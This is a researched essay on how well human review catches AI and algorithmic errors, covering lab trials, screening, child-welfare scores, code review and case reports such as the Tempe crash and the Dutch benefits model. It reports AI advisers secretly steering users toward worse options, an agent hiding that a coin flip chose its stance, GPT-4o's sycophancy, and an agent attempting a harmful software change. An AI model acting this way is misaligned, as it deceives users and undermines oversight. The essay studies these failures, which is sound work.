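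All the participants had passed a test of causal inference, the branch of statistics concerned with cause and effect, and 90% rated themselves proficient or expert. But almost a third had at most two years of experience in analysis, and they were new to farming. Neither experience nor education reliably reduced the agent's influence.

Afterwards, most participants accurately recalled what they had chosen. When asked why they had chosen it, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, while only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. More than half considered the recommendation more their own than the agent's. The data scientist Stephen Turner concludes in *AI advice and expert judgment* (2026) that asking people how much they relied on AI only partly reveals its influence. Participants who followed the agent every time were as confident as the others,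 so their confidence would not have alerted a supervisor.

It is debatable whether the analysts did anything wrong. Both options were defensible each time, and someone with no preference loses nothing obvious by accepting a reasonable suggestion. The analysts may also have found the arguments convincing, as they might have found a colleague's. Alex Imas of Google DeepMind, quoted by 新智元, called the result classic subconscious manipulation. That seems too strong, because the agent openly made honest arguments, although it did conceal that a coin flip had decided which option it argued for.

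Analysts who follow an AI agent's advice judge less independently. A board that hires an analyst expects her own judgement, and a second analyst is a useful check only if she might have chosen differently. If people follow the agent on 86% of decisions, and the four decisions are independent, about 55% of analysts will make all the same choices as the agent. If they chose at random, about 6% would. An agent without assigned preferences chose the same five options in 91% of test runs, so separate teams using the same model could easily agree because of the model. IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports the researchers' warning that this could produce a false consensus.

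The trial was limited to one task with artificial data and an agent instructed to take sides. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. The late registration weakens the borderline results more than the main one, which is far from the 50% expected by chance.

Analyses done with the agent were also less likely to have serious flaws in method or code. About three of 50 did (6%), compared with about six of 11 done without it (55%). The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 without it. But only 11 people worked without the agent, and they had chosen to do so. Chance alone would rarely produce the gap in flaws, but people who decline to use AI may differ from those who accept it in skill, habits or effort. For a fair estimate of the agent's effect, researchers would need to assign people to the two groups at random.

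Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) questions the usual assumption that an expert who delegates the calculations to an agent still makes the important decisions. If the agent does improve the work, its influence is harder to notice. An experienced colleague checking the work would find cleaner code and fewer mistakes, and would have no reason to object to the choice of measure.

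An AI adviser designed to mislead people might have a similar effect. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sabour, Liu and 14 co-authors in which 233 participants got AI advice on everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy or how to respond to criticism at work. Each decision had one best option and three worse ones. One adviser was neutral, another secretly promoted a worse option, and a third did so using established persuasion techniques.

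The two misaligned advisers raised the odds that people preferred the worse option roughly five- to eightfold. If 20% of people would have preferred it anyway, a fivefold increase in the odds raises that to about 56%. In the financial decisions, 87% and 79% of participants still called these two advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for the neutral one. A company that monitored such an adviser through user ratings would see somewhat lower ratings, but most users would still call it helpful.

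### Attempts to reduce over-reliance

Neither experience nor training in AI fully protected reviewers from wrong suggestions. The very experienced radiologists resisted them more than twice as often as the inexperienced ones, but still accepted too many. Training may have helped Qazi's physicians somewhat, but everyone in the trial had it, so there is no untrained group for comparison.

Explanations of the AI's advice have had mixed results. Across the pooled experiments, they made no significant difference, and neither did showing the AI's confidence. Explanations seem to help more when people can check them against the case. In Bogani and co-authors' email study, concepts such as "time pressure" helped people deal with the model's mistakes, perhaps because people could confirm the concepts by reading the email.

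Nudges are meant to direct a reviewer's attention without restricting her choice. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested one on 72 physicians with AI training, each of whom assessed six written cases. According to the trial's registration by Lahore University of Management Sciences, the nudge reminded physicians of the model's usual accuracy and colour-coded each recommendation to show how confident they could be in it.

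A reminder that the model is right 90% of the time, for example, applies equally to every case, so it can make a physician more or less cautious but can't help her choose which cases to check. The colours can help her choose if they are accurate. Suppose the model is wrong on ten cases in 100, and the warning colour appears on seven of those ten and on nine of the 90 it gets right. She can then concentrate on 16 cases, and the model is wrong on almost half of them. But the other three errors carry a reassuring colour, so she may check them less carefully than she would without colours.

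Another common proposal is to ask people to decide before they see the advice. This brought no benefit in the heart-sound study. One possible reason is that people can still give up an opinion they have formed. In the analyst trial, analysts who had already taken the opposite position switched to the agent's 60% of the time. That is lower than the 86% for all decisions, so having a view may offer some protection. But the analysts chose when to state a view, and those who did may have felt more strongly about it.

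Herdağdelen and his co-authors propose changes to the agent instead. It could point out each choice that depends on judgement, ask for the user's view first, or make the best case for every option. Turner suggests that analysts can already request some of this in their standing instructions to a coding agent. The trial tested none of these changes. Making the best case for every option would at least give analysts the argument for the other side, which many of them never heard.

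Having reviewers judge a case before they see the AI's advice may still be useful even where it doesn't improve the final decision. A reviewer's first answer shows what she would have done without the AI, and comparing it with her final answer shows how often she changes her mind and whether she was right to. The analysts' own accounts could not have shown this. Engineers who later train the model on reviewers' decisions would also have a set of answers that the model had not influenced.

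## Field trials and records of systems in use

In Sweden's public breast screening programme, two radiologists normally read every scan. The MASAI trial tested using AI to decide whether a scan needs one reader or two. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to this AI-supported screening or to standard double reading.

### Dividing the reading of mammograms

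*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* describes software that gives each scan a score from 1 to 10. One radiologist read the scans that scored 1 to 9, and two read those that scored 10. The radiologists also used the software to help them spot cancers. Because a radiologist read every scan, the AI could not clear a woman by itself.

If a tenth of scans score 10, this arrangement takes 1.1 readings per scan instead of 2, a reduction of 45%. The actual reduction was 44%, according to an expert panel's position paper, *European Cancer Prevention Organization on cancer screening*. Radiologists also found more cancers with AI support (6.4 per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0) without a significant rise in false positives. An interim analysis of the first 80,033 women, described in *Augmentation or erosion?*, had found a smaller difference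 (6.1 per 1,000, compared with 5.1) that could have been due to chance.

Finding more cancers does not always help patients, because some grow too slowly to cause harm. Interval cancers are a harder test. These are cancers that screening missed and that doctors diagnosed before the next round, or within two years of the last one. Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening*, reported them in January 2026:

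| | AI-supported | Standard double reading |
|---|---|---|
| Interval cancers per 1,000 women | 1.55 | 1.76 |
| Share of cancers that screening found (sensitivity) | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| Share of women without cancer whom screening cleared (specificity) | 98.5% | 98.5% |

The ASCO Post's *Interval Cancer Rate With AI-Supported Mammography Screening* gives the group sizes as 53,043 and 52,872, so the first row represents about 82 and 93 cancers. The ratio of the two rates is 0.88, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.65 to 1.18. The trial narrowly met its goal of showing that AI support would not raise the interval cancer rate by more than 20%. It did not show that AI support lowers the rate, since the data are compatible with anything from a 35% decrease to an 18% increase.

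The rise in sensitivity was statistically significant, but sensitivity goes up when radiologists find more cancers at screening, even if just as many women later turn out to have one that screening missed. If the AI group had also had 1.76 interval cancers per 1,000, its sensitivity would still have been about 78%. So roughly two-thirds of the gain came from the extra cancers found at screening, and the value of that part depends on whether those cancers would have become dangerous. The expert panel thinks many would have, because most were small, invasive and had not reached the lymph nodes. The next screening rounds should help to settle this, because if AI support finds dangerous cancers earlier, fewer should turn up later.

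The trial also can't separate the effect of the triage from the effect of the help in spotting cancers. It had no group screened by AI alone, so it doesn't show whether the radiologists improved on the AI.

Norwegian screening data suggest why a single reader was usually enough. The version of the software used in MASAI gave the top score to 87.1% of the cancers that radiologists had found at screening. If a tenth of scans get that score, about one in 23 top-scoring scans contains such a cancer, compared with one in 200 of all scans. The second radiologist therefore reads the scans most likely to contain these cancers. But only 45.0% of interval cancers had the top score, so only one radiologist would read the scans for more than half of the cancers most likely to be missed. A newer version gave the top score to more of the cancers found at screening (93.5%) but to almost the same share of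 interval cancers (44.5%).

In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, described in *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening*, two radiologists read each scan without seeing the AI's result. If the AI's score was high enough, the scan went to a joint discussion even when neither radiologist had flagged it. This kept the radiologists' judgements independent of the AI and did better than conventional reading, but it lost MASAI's main saving in reading work because two people still read every scan.

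### Devices that doctors stop using, and skills that may fade

An AI tool can work well when it is used and still change little overall. The TRICORDER trial, reported in 2026, randomly assigned 205 general practices in London to receive AI stethoscopes or continue as usual. The stethoscopes check for signs of heart failure and two other heart conditions. Practices with the device did not diagnose significantly more heart failure overall, and after a year most had stopped using it or used it rarely.

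Heart failure diagnoses were about twice as common among patients whom doctors examined with the stethoscope as among similar patients elsewhere. This comparison is much weaker than the randomised one, because doctors chose whom to examine and probably picked patients they were already worried about. Even if the device doubled the rate of diagnosis, using it on 5% of patients would raise the total by only 5%, which a trial could easily miss.

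Doctors may use a tool so much that they get worse without it. Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied colonoscopies at four centres in Poland that had introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. In the three months before the centres introduced it, experienced endoscopists found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of colonoscopies. In the three months after, they found one in 22.4% of the colonoscopies they did without AI.

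The study was a before-and-after comparison with no group of centres that never got AI, so anything else that changed at the same time could explain the fall of six percentage points in three months. If the fall does reflect lost skill, the loss is serious. But the centres also performed many more colonoscopies in the second period, and busier doctors may find less. Even with AI, the detection rate in the second period was 25.3%, lower than the earlier rate without it. Randomised trials have found that AI helps endoscopists detect more, so this low rate hints that the patients or the working conditions had changed too. The study is a good reason to measure unaided performance regularly, but it is weak evidence of how much skill the doctors lost.

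### Wrong scores at a child-welfare hotline

In August 2016, Allegheny County in Pennsylvania began showing a risk score to the child-welfare hotline workers who decide whether the county should investigate a family after a report of abuse or neglect. The software uses county records to predict whether a child will be removed from home or reported again, and displays a score from 1 to 20. If the predicted risk of removal is high enough, it also shows a flag, and the worker needs a supervisor's approval not to investigate.

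For some time, faulty database queries returned zeros for some of the software's inputs, so it displayed wrong scores. De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020), in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, recalculated the scores that workers should have seen.

The glitch is useful because it created a natural experiment. A family with a worrying record normally has a high score, so when a worker decides to investigate, researchers can't tell whether she responded to the record or to the score. During the glitch, some families with worrying records had only middling scores, which let researchers separate the two influences. They could not ethically have created this situation by showing workers wrong scores on purpose.

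The workers used more than the displayed score to decide which families to investigate. When that score was between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of the families for whom it was too low, compared with around 30% of the others. Their concern was usually justified, since investigators opened a case for more than half of the families they visited in the first group, compared with 15% of the rest.

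Workers also resisted some scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all flagged families, but only 57% of those flagged by mistake.

However, the glitch's errors were not random. In a later reanalysis, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, found that they could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about a case. Families whose scores were too low may therefore have already been in more danger than other families, in ways that were obvious from the phone call.

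The reanalysis compared families with the same correct score, adjusting for the month, the worker and the type of allegation. When the displayed score was too low, the odds of an investigation were about 1.7 times as high as when it was right, and the odds that an investigation led to services or reopened an earlier case were about 2.8 times as high. A low score would hardly make workers more likely to investigate, so these families must have differed in ways the correct score did not capture. This is strong evidence that workers used other information, but it does not show how often they would catch a wrong score if the families were otherwise the same.

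The glitch was widespread but often mild. Only 22% of the 10,946 referrals had exactly the right score. The flag was missing for 1,958 of the 2,849 families who should have had one, and workers investigated these families about as often as those with a correct flag. Most of the families missing a flag still had fairly high scores, so workers had some warning.

Mistaken flags were much rarer, with only 41 in the reanalysis. They seem to have made an investigation more likely, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to services, but neither result was firm with so few cases. If the first is real, it is consistent with the 57% in the earlier study, because workers could have rejected mistaken flags more often than correct ones and still investigated these families more than similar families without a flag. The asymmetry makes sense because a worker needed a supervisor's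 approval to ignore a flag but could investigate an unflagged family on her own.

Workers could catch errors because they heard the report itself and could look up the correct records in the county's data system. Many had also learned the job before the tool existed. De-Arteaga and her co-authors ask whether people hired later would do as well, a question they cannot answer from the data.

Many overrides can indicate a fault like this one, but only if somebody compares them and looks for a common cause.

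Workers also reduced a racial difference in the software's recommendations. If the county had investigated the highest-scoring families automatically, it would have investigated 68% of Black children and 50% of white children, according to GroupLens' *How Child Welfare Workers Reduce Racial Disparities in Algorithmic Decisions*. Workers who had the score investigated 50% of Black children and 43% of white children. In interviews, most said they had not set out to reduce the gap. They thought the software gave too much weight to a family's past contact with public services, and they tried to read the records in context. Fogliato and colleagues found that the gap in workers' decisions was about the same before and after the county adopted the software, so workers seem to have kept the software from widening it.

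A smaller gap doesn't prove that the decisions were better for the children. For that, researchers need to know what happened to them afterwards.

### What happened to the children

Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, followed 4,681 children in a large Colorado county through hospital records. Teams of about five social workers decided whether to investigate reports about families. When a family was first reported during the trial, software randomly determined whether the team could see a risk score, which predicted the chance that a child would enter foster care within two years. The score used the family's history but not the new allegation.

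The main outcome was an index of six kinds of hospital visit that can be signs of abuse or neglect, such as visits for injuries. Access to the score lowered the index by 0.05 standard deviations. Hospital visits for injuries fell by 21%, from about 17 to 13 per 100 children, though this result alone could be due to chance. The share of children with extremely high values on the index fell from about 1.5% to 0.6%.

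Teams with the score chose differently among families with similar scores, but they did not investigate more families overall or investigate high-scoring families more often. Children whom they decided not to investigate went on to have fewer of these hospital visits than the corresponding children in the control group. When they investigated, they found an injury about 11% of the time, compared with 6% for teams without the score.

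In their meeting notes, teams with the score more often mentioned siblings and custody, and used more words about timing, such as "new" and "prior". Grimon and Mills think the score helped because it summarised a long family history, which left the team more time to consider how the new report fitted into it. Nearly all the benefit came from complicated cases, such as those in which the team expressed uncertainty in its notes.

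The results are encouraging but not very secure. The main effect was only just statistically significant (p = 0.046). The researchers had chosen the six kinds of visit in advance, but not how to combine them. They found no clear change in the number of children reported again or removed from home, although the trial was too small to rule out a substantial change in removals.

Colorado law would not have allowed a group in which the algorithm decided alone, so Grimon and Mills estimated how well it could have done. They assumed that no harm would have come from skipping the investigation of children whom the workers investigated but the algorithm would have skipped. Even with this generous assumption, the algorithm did slightly worse than workers with the score, at any realistic estimate of how much an investigation helps. The difference was well within the margin of error, so it supports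 only the claim that workers with the score did about as well as the algorithm could have done at its best. In their abstract, Grimon and Mills go further and say that the workers would outperform it.

A simpler comparison supports giving workers discretion. Among children with the highest score whom teams did not investigate, later harm was about 0.6 standard deviations above average when the team could not see the score, but only 0.1 above when it could. Requiring teams to investigate every child with the highest score would therefore have prevented little additional harm.

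### When people look at the score last

A similar tool in Douglas County, also in Colorado, seems to have changed very few decisions. Eiermann, Fitzpatrick and colleagues analysed transcripts of team meetings covering 207 referrals, some of which had a score, and found only two cases in which a high score changed the decision (*How Do (Human) Child Welfare Workers Respond to Machine-Generated Risk Scores?*, 2026).

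When the score agreed with the team's view, people took it as confirmation. They ignored scores in the middle of the range. One caseworker said of a 12, "That's a very neutral number for me." When a score contradicted them, they usually looked for a reason the software was wrong. Often the reason was sensible, for example that the software could not know about a recent divorce or a parent who had just stopped drinking. But nobody questioned a score that agreed with the team, even though it had the same limitations.

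When teams saw the score may explain part of the contrast with Grimon and Mills. In Douglas County, the instructions told teams to open the score after they had discussed the case and reached an initial decision. In the other county, someone read out the score after the allegation, before the team deliberated. Seeing the score early can affect what a team discusses, rather than only confirming or challenging a decision it has already made. Asking reviewers to decide first protects their independence but may lose this benefit. Nobody has tested the order directly in child welfare, and the two counties differed in other ways.

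The Douglas County transcripts are limited because the recordings come from soon after the tool's introduction, and the caseworkers knew researchers would study the recordings. Transcripts also record only what people say. The data analysts who followed an AI agent's advice in Anthropic's trial rarely mentioned the agent when they explained their choices, so a score might influence a caseworker without coming up in the discussion.

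### Judges who overrule an algorithm

Some people are much better than others at overriding an algorithm's recommendation. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (2023), Angelova, Dobbie and Yang studied American judges who can override an algorithm when deciding whether to release defendants before trial. They found that 90% of the judges did worse than the algorithm when overriding it, and that most of these judges' overrides were no better than random choices. The other 10% did better than the algorithm.

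This is hard to measure because nobody finds out whether a jailed defendant would have committed a crime or missed a court date if released. The researchers relied on the fact that courts assign cases to judges almost at random. If two judges see similar defendants and one releases more of them, the outcomes of those additional releases help show what would have happened to the people the stricter judge detained. This method works only if the assignment is close to random, and it requires some extrapolation to defendants whom almost every judge would detain.

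The more successful judges seemed to make better use of information the algorithm lacked and to react less strongly to striking but uninformative details. So having relevant information is not enough. A test like the one that revealed emergency physicians' extra knowledge could show that judges as a group have useful information, even if most of them use it badly.

A court could respond by giving more discretion to the judges whose overrides had worked out well. But it would need a long record for each judge, and agreement about what counts as a good decision. For example, a judge may detain someone to protect a particular witness, and a measure based on all kinds of misconduct would hardly capture that benefit.

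### Code review after output doubles

Software companies keep unusually detailed records of code review. A developer proposes a change, called a pull request, and a colleague normally reads it before it becomes part of the product. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at one company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling output with AI.

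The company reached that point after ten months. The average number of pull requests per active developer rose from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. The median change grew from 35 lines to 61, whereas it would have shrunk if developers had simply split up their work.

AI may not have caused all of this increase. Developers who started using AI produced about 1.5 times as much as before, relative to colleagues whose use of AI had not changed. The rest of the increase happened for everyone at about the same time, so He and colleagues can't tell how much of it came from AI. The 1.5 figure is also uncertain, because developers chose when to start using AI and how heavily to use it.

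Human review did not keep up:

| Share of pull requests with | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| A review by at least one person | 89% | 68% |
| A written comment from a human reviewer | 39% | 21% |
| A review by AI | 19% | 84% |

The number of pull requests grew 3.1 times, while the number of people reviewing them grew 1.5 times. On these figures, people reviewed more than twice as many changes as before, but the number that no person reviewed rose about ninefold. When people did review a change, they increasingly approved it without comment.

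Yet the share of changes that developers later reversed did not rise. Developers were also no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. This suggests that quality did not suddenly collapse. Much of the earlier human review may have caught little, or the AI reviewers may have caught as much as the human reviewers had.

But developers reverse a change only after somebody notices a problem. If fewer people read the code, they may notice fewer problems, so the reversal rate could stay flat while hidden faults build up. Security holes and code that is hard to maintain may take years to cause trouble. He and colleagues say their measures miss such costs. The company was also a favourable case, with unlimited AI budgets and many new projects.

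Public code shows a similar decline in review, though AI may not be the only cause. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) examined more than 2,000 software projects from organisations that work on AI. People reviewed about 80% of changes with no sign of AI, and the rate for AI-assisted changes was typically about eight points lower. This gap disappeared when the analysis was weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people accounted for much of it. The lowest rates, below 30%, were among heavy users of automation, whom the paper calls "fleet operators". But even in early 2024, before such tools were common, only about half of this group's changes had a human review.

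*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most AI-assisted open-source changes were closed without any explicit review. Contributors with little ownership of the code got these changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did, the reverse of the pattern for changes written by people alone. Reviewers normally look harder at work from people who do not know the code well, but they seem to have done this less when the work was AI-assisted.

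### Approving what an agent does

Coding agents also ask for permission before actions such as running a command or editing a file. Anthropic reported in 2026 that users of its agent Claude Code approved about 93% of these requests.

The 93% approval rate alone doesn't show whether the reviewers were careless. If 93% of the proposed actions were fine, a perfect reviewer would also approve 93%. Judging the reviewers requires knowing how many of the bad actions they approved.

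Many users stop approving individual actions. New users let the agent run with automatic approval in about 20% of sessions, while users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. They appear to move from checking every step to watching the work and stepping in when something looks wrong.

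This may be a better use of attention than clicking "yes" hundreds of times. But it works only for mistakes a person can see in time, and a deleted file may be gone before anyone interrupts. The comparison also involves different groups of people. Those who stay for 750 sessions may have trusted the agent more from the start, or had easier work for it, so the comparison doesn't show how practice changes a typical user.

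### Why some field results look better than laboratory results

The field trials had better results than the laboratory studies partly because they used a different comparison. The disappointing laboratory results came from comparing people who had AI with either people alone or AI alone, whichever did better. The MASAI trial and Grimon and Mills's trial compared people who had AI only with people working without it. Their good results don't contradict the laboratory findings, because AI usually helped people in the laboratory too.

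How the work is divided also matters. In most experiments, participants had to choose between their own answer and the AI's. In MASAI, the AI mainly directed the radiologists' attention, so no one had to decide whether to believe it about a particular woman. A wrong score could still do harm, because a mammogram with a low score had one reader instead of two, but that reader could still find a cancer. Screening suits this scheme well, since radiologists read hundreds of images a week and most show no sign of cancer, as *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* points out.

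When people divide work with AI, the important parts may still go unchecked. The software company also used AI to relieve its reviewers, but the AI completely replaced human review of many changes. MASAI's designers set a minimum of one human reader in advance and then measured the cancers that screening missed. The company mainly measured the number of changes merged, which would have been just as high if nobody had read them.

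Participants in an experiment often see exactly what the AI sees, but a child-welfare worker knows what the caller said, which the risk scores in Allegheny County and Colorado left out. She can have a good reason to disagree with a score even if she is worse than the software at weighing past records. In Grimon and Mills's trial, the workers also knew roughly what the score covered, which made it easier to see what they could add. This advantage may not last, because language models can read notes of a call, and a tool that used those notes would probably predict better and leave the worker less to add.

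Field workers have usually had more practice than laboratory participants, and some of them learn how their decisions turned out. A radiologist can find out which of the women she called back for more tests had cancer, but a hotline worker may never hear what happened to a family she decided not to investigate.

Both MASAI and the Allegheny study involved professionals who had learned their work before the AI arrived. Their successors may learn it while using AI. If the Polish colonoscopy results reflect a loss of skill, even experienced doctors can lose some of their ability within months, and people who have never worked without AI may not develop it. A hospital could check for this by having its staff handle some cases without AI and tracking the results over several years.

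## Case reports and the question of who answers for a decision

After a serious failure, investigators can sometimes reconstruct what a reviewer saw and did in far more detail than researchers record in any trial. Unlike accuracy figures, their reports also raise the question of who should answer for a decision that a person and a machine made together.

### The test car in Tempe

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car that was driving itself through Tempe, Arizona, killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. The NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) gives this sequence from the car's own data:

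| Seconds before impact | What happened |
|---|---|
| 5.6 | Radar detected the woman, and the software classified her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 | The software reclassified her as an unknown object, standing still |
| 4.2 to 2.7 | The classification switched back and forth between vehicle and unknown object |
| 2.6 | The software classified her as a bicycle |
| 1.5 | She became an unknown object again, partly in the car's lane, and the software planned to steer around her |
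| 1.2 | She became a bicycle in the car's path, and the software held off braking for one second |
| 0.2 | The software sounded an alarm and planned to slow down gradually |
| 0.02 | The operator began to steer |

The software had a category for pedestrians but never put the woman in it. Even a correct label might not have been enough, because the software could predict a crossing away from a crosswalk only after tracking someone steadily as a pedestrian. Each time her classification changed, it also discarded her earlier positions, so it kept treating her as an object that had just appeared, even as she walked across the road.

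Of the six faults, this is mainly a missing category, but engineers had written some of the rules by hand. They had chosen to discard the earlier positions, and they had added the one-second delay so that false alarms would not make the car brake violently. The car travelled about 60 feet in that second. More labelled images of pedestrians might have made the classification steadier but would not have changed either rule.

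People at Uber already knew what the software lacked. Operators told investigators that they sometimes met people crossing mid-road, and Uber's training prepared them for it, so this was not the kind of unprecedented event that worried L.A. Paul. Operators could also tag odd behaviour by the car on a tablet, and this feedback could have led to a repair if someone had used it to change the design. Uber changed the design after the crash. The revised software could expect a pedestrian to cross anywhere and kept an object's earlier positions when its classification changed, and Uber gradually removed the delay.

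Review could have prevented the crash too. The NTSB estimates that an attentive operator would have had two to four seconds to react. The operator was looking down for 34% of the time the car was moving, including about five of the last six seconds, and her phone was streaming a television show. She had completed the route 73 times with the software driving. Like Bainbridge, the investigators concluded that people are very poor at watching for rare failures.

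Uber's arrangements made this worse. About five months earlier, the company had cut the crew from two operators to one. It filmed operators at work but rarely reviewed the videos. The software did not alert the operator when the one-second delay began, although she was the main safeguard at that moment. Uber had also set Volvo's emergency braking to turn off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash with 20 versions of the pedestrian's movements, assuming perfect sensors. Its braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and reduced the impact speed to below 10 mph in the other three.

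### An update to GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI began withdrawing an update to GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, four days after starting to release it. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

The update trained the model toward the wrong target, partly because of user feedback. OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals, and the update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The company believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

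A small example with invented scores shows how that can happen. Suppose an honest answer scores 8 on the main signal and 5 on users' thumbs ratings, while a flattering answer scores 6 and 9. Training on the main signal alone favours the honest answer, but once the thumbs ratings make up more than a third of the total weight, training favours the flattering one. A thumbs-up records whether an answer pleased someone at that moment, and OpenAI conceded in its first statement, quoted in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback".

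Before the launch, some expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off, though they didn't identify sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI had no launch test for sycophancy. Its other tests looked good, a small group of users who tried the model seemed to like it, and the company decided to launch it.

That user trial was a weak check because OpenAI judges such trials partly by thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal it had just added to training. If users tend to reward flattery, a more flattering model will do well in both training and the trial.

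OpenAI now calls the launch a mistake and has promised to let testers' judgements block a release even when the measurements look good. The mistake is easier to see in hindsight. The company had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, and testers may have felt uneasy about some that turned out well. Stopping whenever testers feel uneasy could delay good updates, and one case can't show how reliable their unease is.

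Feedback of a different kind also helped catch the fault. Within two days of completing the release, OpenAI concluded from early usage and internal signals, including what users were telling it, that something was wrong. People may well reward flattery when they rate a single answer, but complain about it after a weekend of using the model.

### The Dutch benefits model

From 2013 to 2019, the Dutch tax authorities used a model to choose which applications for childcare and housing benefit their staff should check by hand. Each month, officials reviewed the applications with the highest risk scores and decided whether the applicants qualified. Although a person made every decision about entitlement, the model became part of a scandal in which the authorities falsely accused tens of thousands of parents of fraud. The Dutch government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

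Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the officials had no access to the information behind a score. One input was Dutch citizenship, and applicants without it received higher scores. The Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, ruled in July 2020 that this use of nationality was unlawful and discriminatory.

There were at least two faults. The model was meant to estimate the risk that an application contained an error, but a parliamentary inquiry found in 2024 that the authorities had confused this with the risk of fraud. For that use, the model had the wrong target. Nationality may also have been a shortcut. If it predicted errors at all, perhaps because newcomers found the forms harder, the reason had nothing to do with honesty.

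The model selected families without Dutch citizenship more often, but officials could not see this by reviewing files one at a time, however carefully they did it. An official could use a single file to check whether that family qualified, but finding the fault required comparing the selected families with the rest.

The benefits agency's study, *Resultaten van het onderzoek naar de gevolgen van de handmatige behandeling* (2024), puts the number of selected applications at almost 93,000, of which about 26,000 were for childcare benefit. Officials reduced or stopped the benefit in 60% to 70% of cases. We can learn little about the model's accuracy from this rate without knowing how many randomly chosen applications the same officials would have cut. Amnesty International notes that a missing signature on a childcare contract could be enough for an applicant to lose the whole benefit.

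The agency also compared 1,200 of these cases with 1,200 that had reached officials by other routes, and found no sign that officials had treated the model's cases more harshly. But the agency had considered the comparison cases high-risk too, so the study can't show how officials would have treated a family that nobody suspected. The comparison group for housing benefit was also unsuitable.

In the childcare files, among 600 families selected by the model, 221 gave no answer or an incomplete one to a letter requesting information, and officials sent a reminder to 71 of them (32%). In the comparison group, they reminded 14 of 197 (7%). The researchers consider a missing reminder a failing by the agency, because officials then went straight to reducing or stopping the benefit.

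Amnesty International describes the model as a small part of the scandal, alongside harsh rules, rigid readings of the law and pressure to recover enough money to pay for the fraud checks. Without the model, different families might have come under suspicion, but officials would probably have treated them much the same way.

The most useful feedback would have come from the parents. When they tried to find out which information was wrong or which document was missing, officials often did not answer.

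### Which cases come to light

Human review sometimes works. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports in its *Incident Report* that, during a test it ran in July 2026, a human reviewer refused a harmful change that an AI agent had tried to make to public software. The fault was again a wrong target, since the agent was trying to complete its task by means the testers did not want. AISI cautions that the few events it observed, under very specific conditions, can't show how likely such behaviour is elsewhere.

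Case reports can also overrepresent failures of human review. On the road, such a failure can cause a crash and an official investigation, while a successful takeover may leave only a log entry. Uber's test cars had driven the Tempe route about 50,000 times. Even if operators had dealt with 99 of 100 dangerous situations on those trips, the single case that investigators examined would still have been a failure.

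In software, the opposite distortion is common, and case reports often overrepresent successful reviews. A reviewer who spots a harmful change can report it, but one who approves it by mistake has nothing to report until the harm appears. So neither the Tempe crash nor the refused change shows how often human monitors or reviewers succeed.

### Reasons that do not rest on accuracy

Suppose a model decided benefit claims more accurately than officials, and that officials who reviewed its decisions made them slightly worse. Some people would still want an official to decide, and they could have good reasons.

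An official can explain herself to a court, lose her job or apologise, while a model can do none of this in a way that would satisfy someone it had harmed. But we normally hold people responsible only for what they could control and what they knew or should have known. The Dutch officials controlled the benefit decision, but they did not know why the family was under suspicion. They could therefore answer for the decision but hardly for the selection that led to it.

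Responsibility also does not require a person to check every decision. If a car's brakes fail because of a design error, we can hold the manufacturer responsible even though no employee approved that particular use of the brakes. The argument shows that someone must answer for the system, but it does not by itself show that this should be a reviewer.

A person can also listen to an objection. In *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions*, Ji (2026) observes that research on human oversight usually focuses on the professional who uses the system. Ji thinks the central question is whether the person affected by the decision can understand, question and help reshape it. The Dutch parents could not do this even though they had a human reviewer.

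Applicants selected by the Dutch model filed about 3,700 formal objections and 334 court appeals. Even if every objection came from someone whose benefit was cut, that is only about one objection for every 16 cuts. The low figure is poor evidence that the other cuts were right, because people can't easily contest a decision when nobody will tell them the reasons.

Objections can improve accuracy, since applicants know things that their files leave out. But objections would be worth hearing even if they didn't, because someone who has lost a benefit has a claim to an explanation whether or not the decision was correct.

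Researchers have also studied what a person could change to get a different result, such as paying off a debt before applying for a loan. Ji points out that this research usually treats the system's goal as fixed. It would have been little help to a Dutch parent who objected that citizenship should not count at all.

That objection concerns a policy. Elected representatives can debate and vote on whether to check non-citizens more often. In the Netherlands, that choice became an input to a model, and for years politicians could not get meaningful information about how the model worked. Parliament had the model published only after the authorities had stopped using it.

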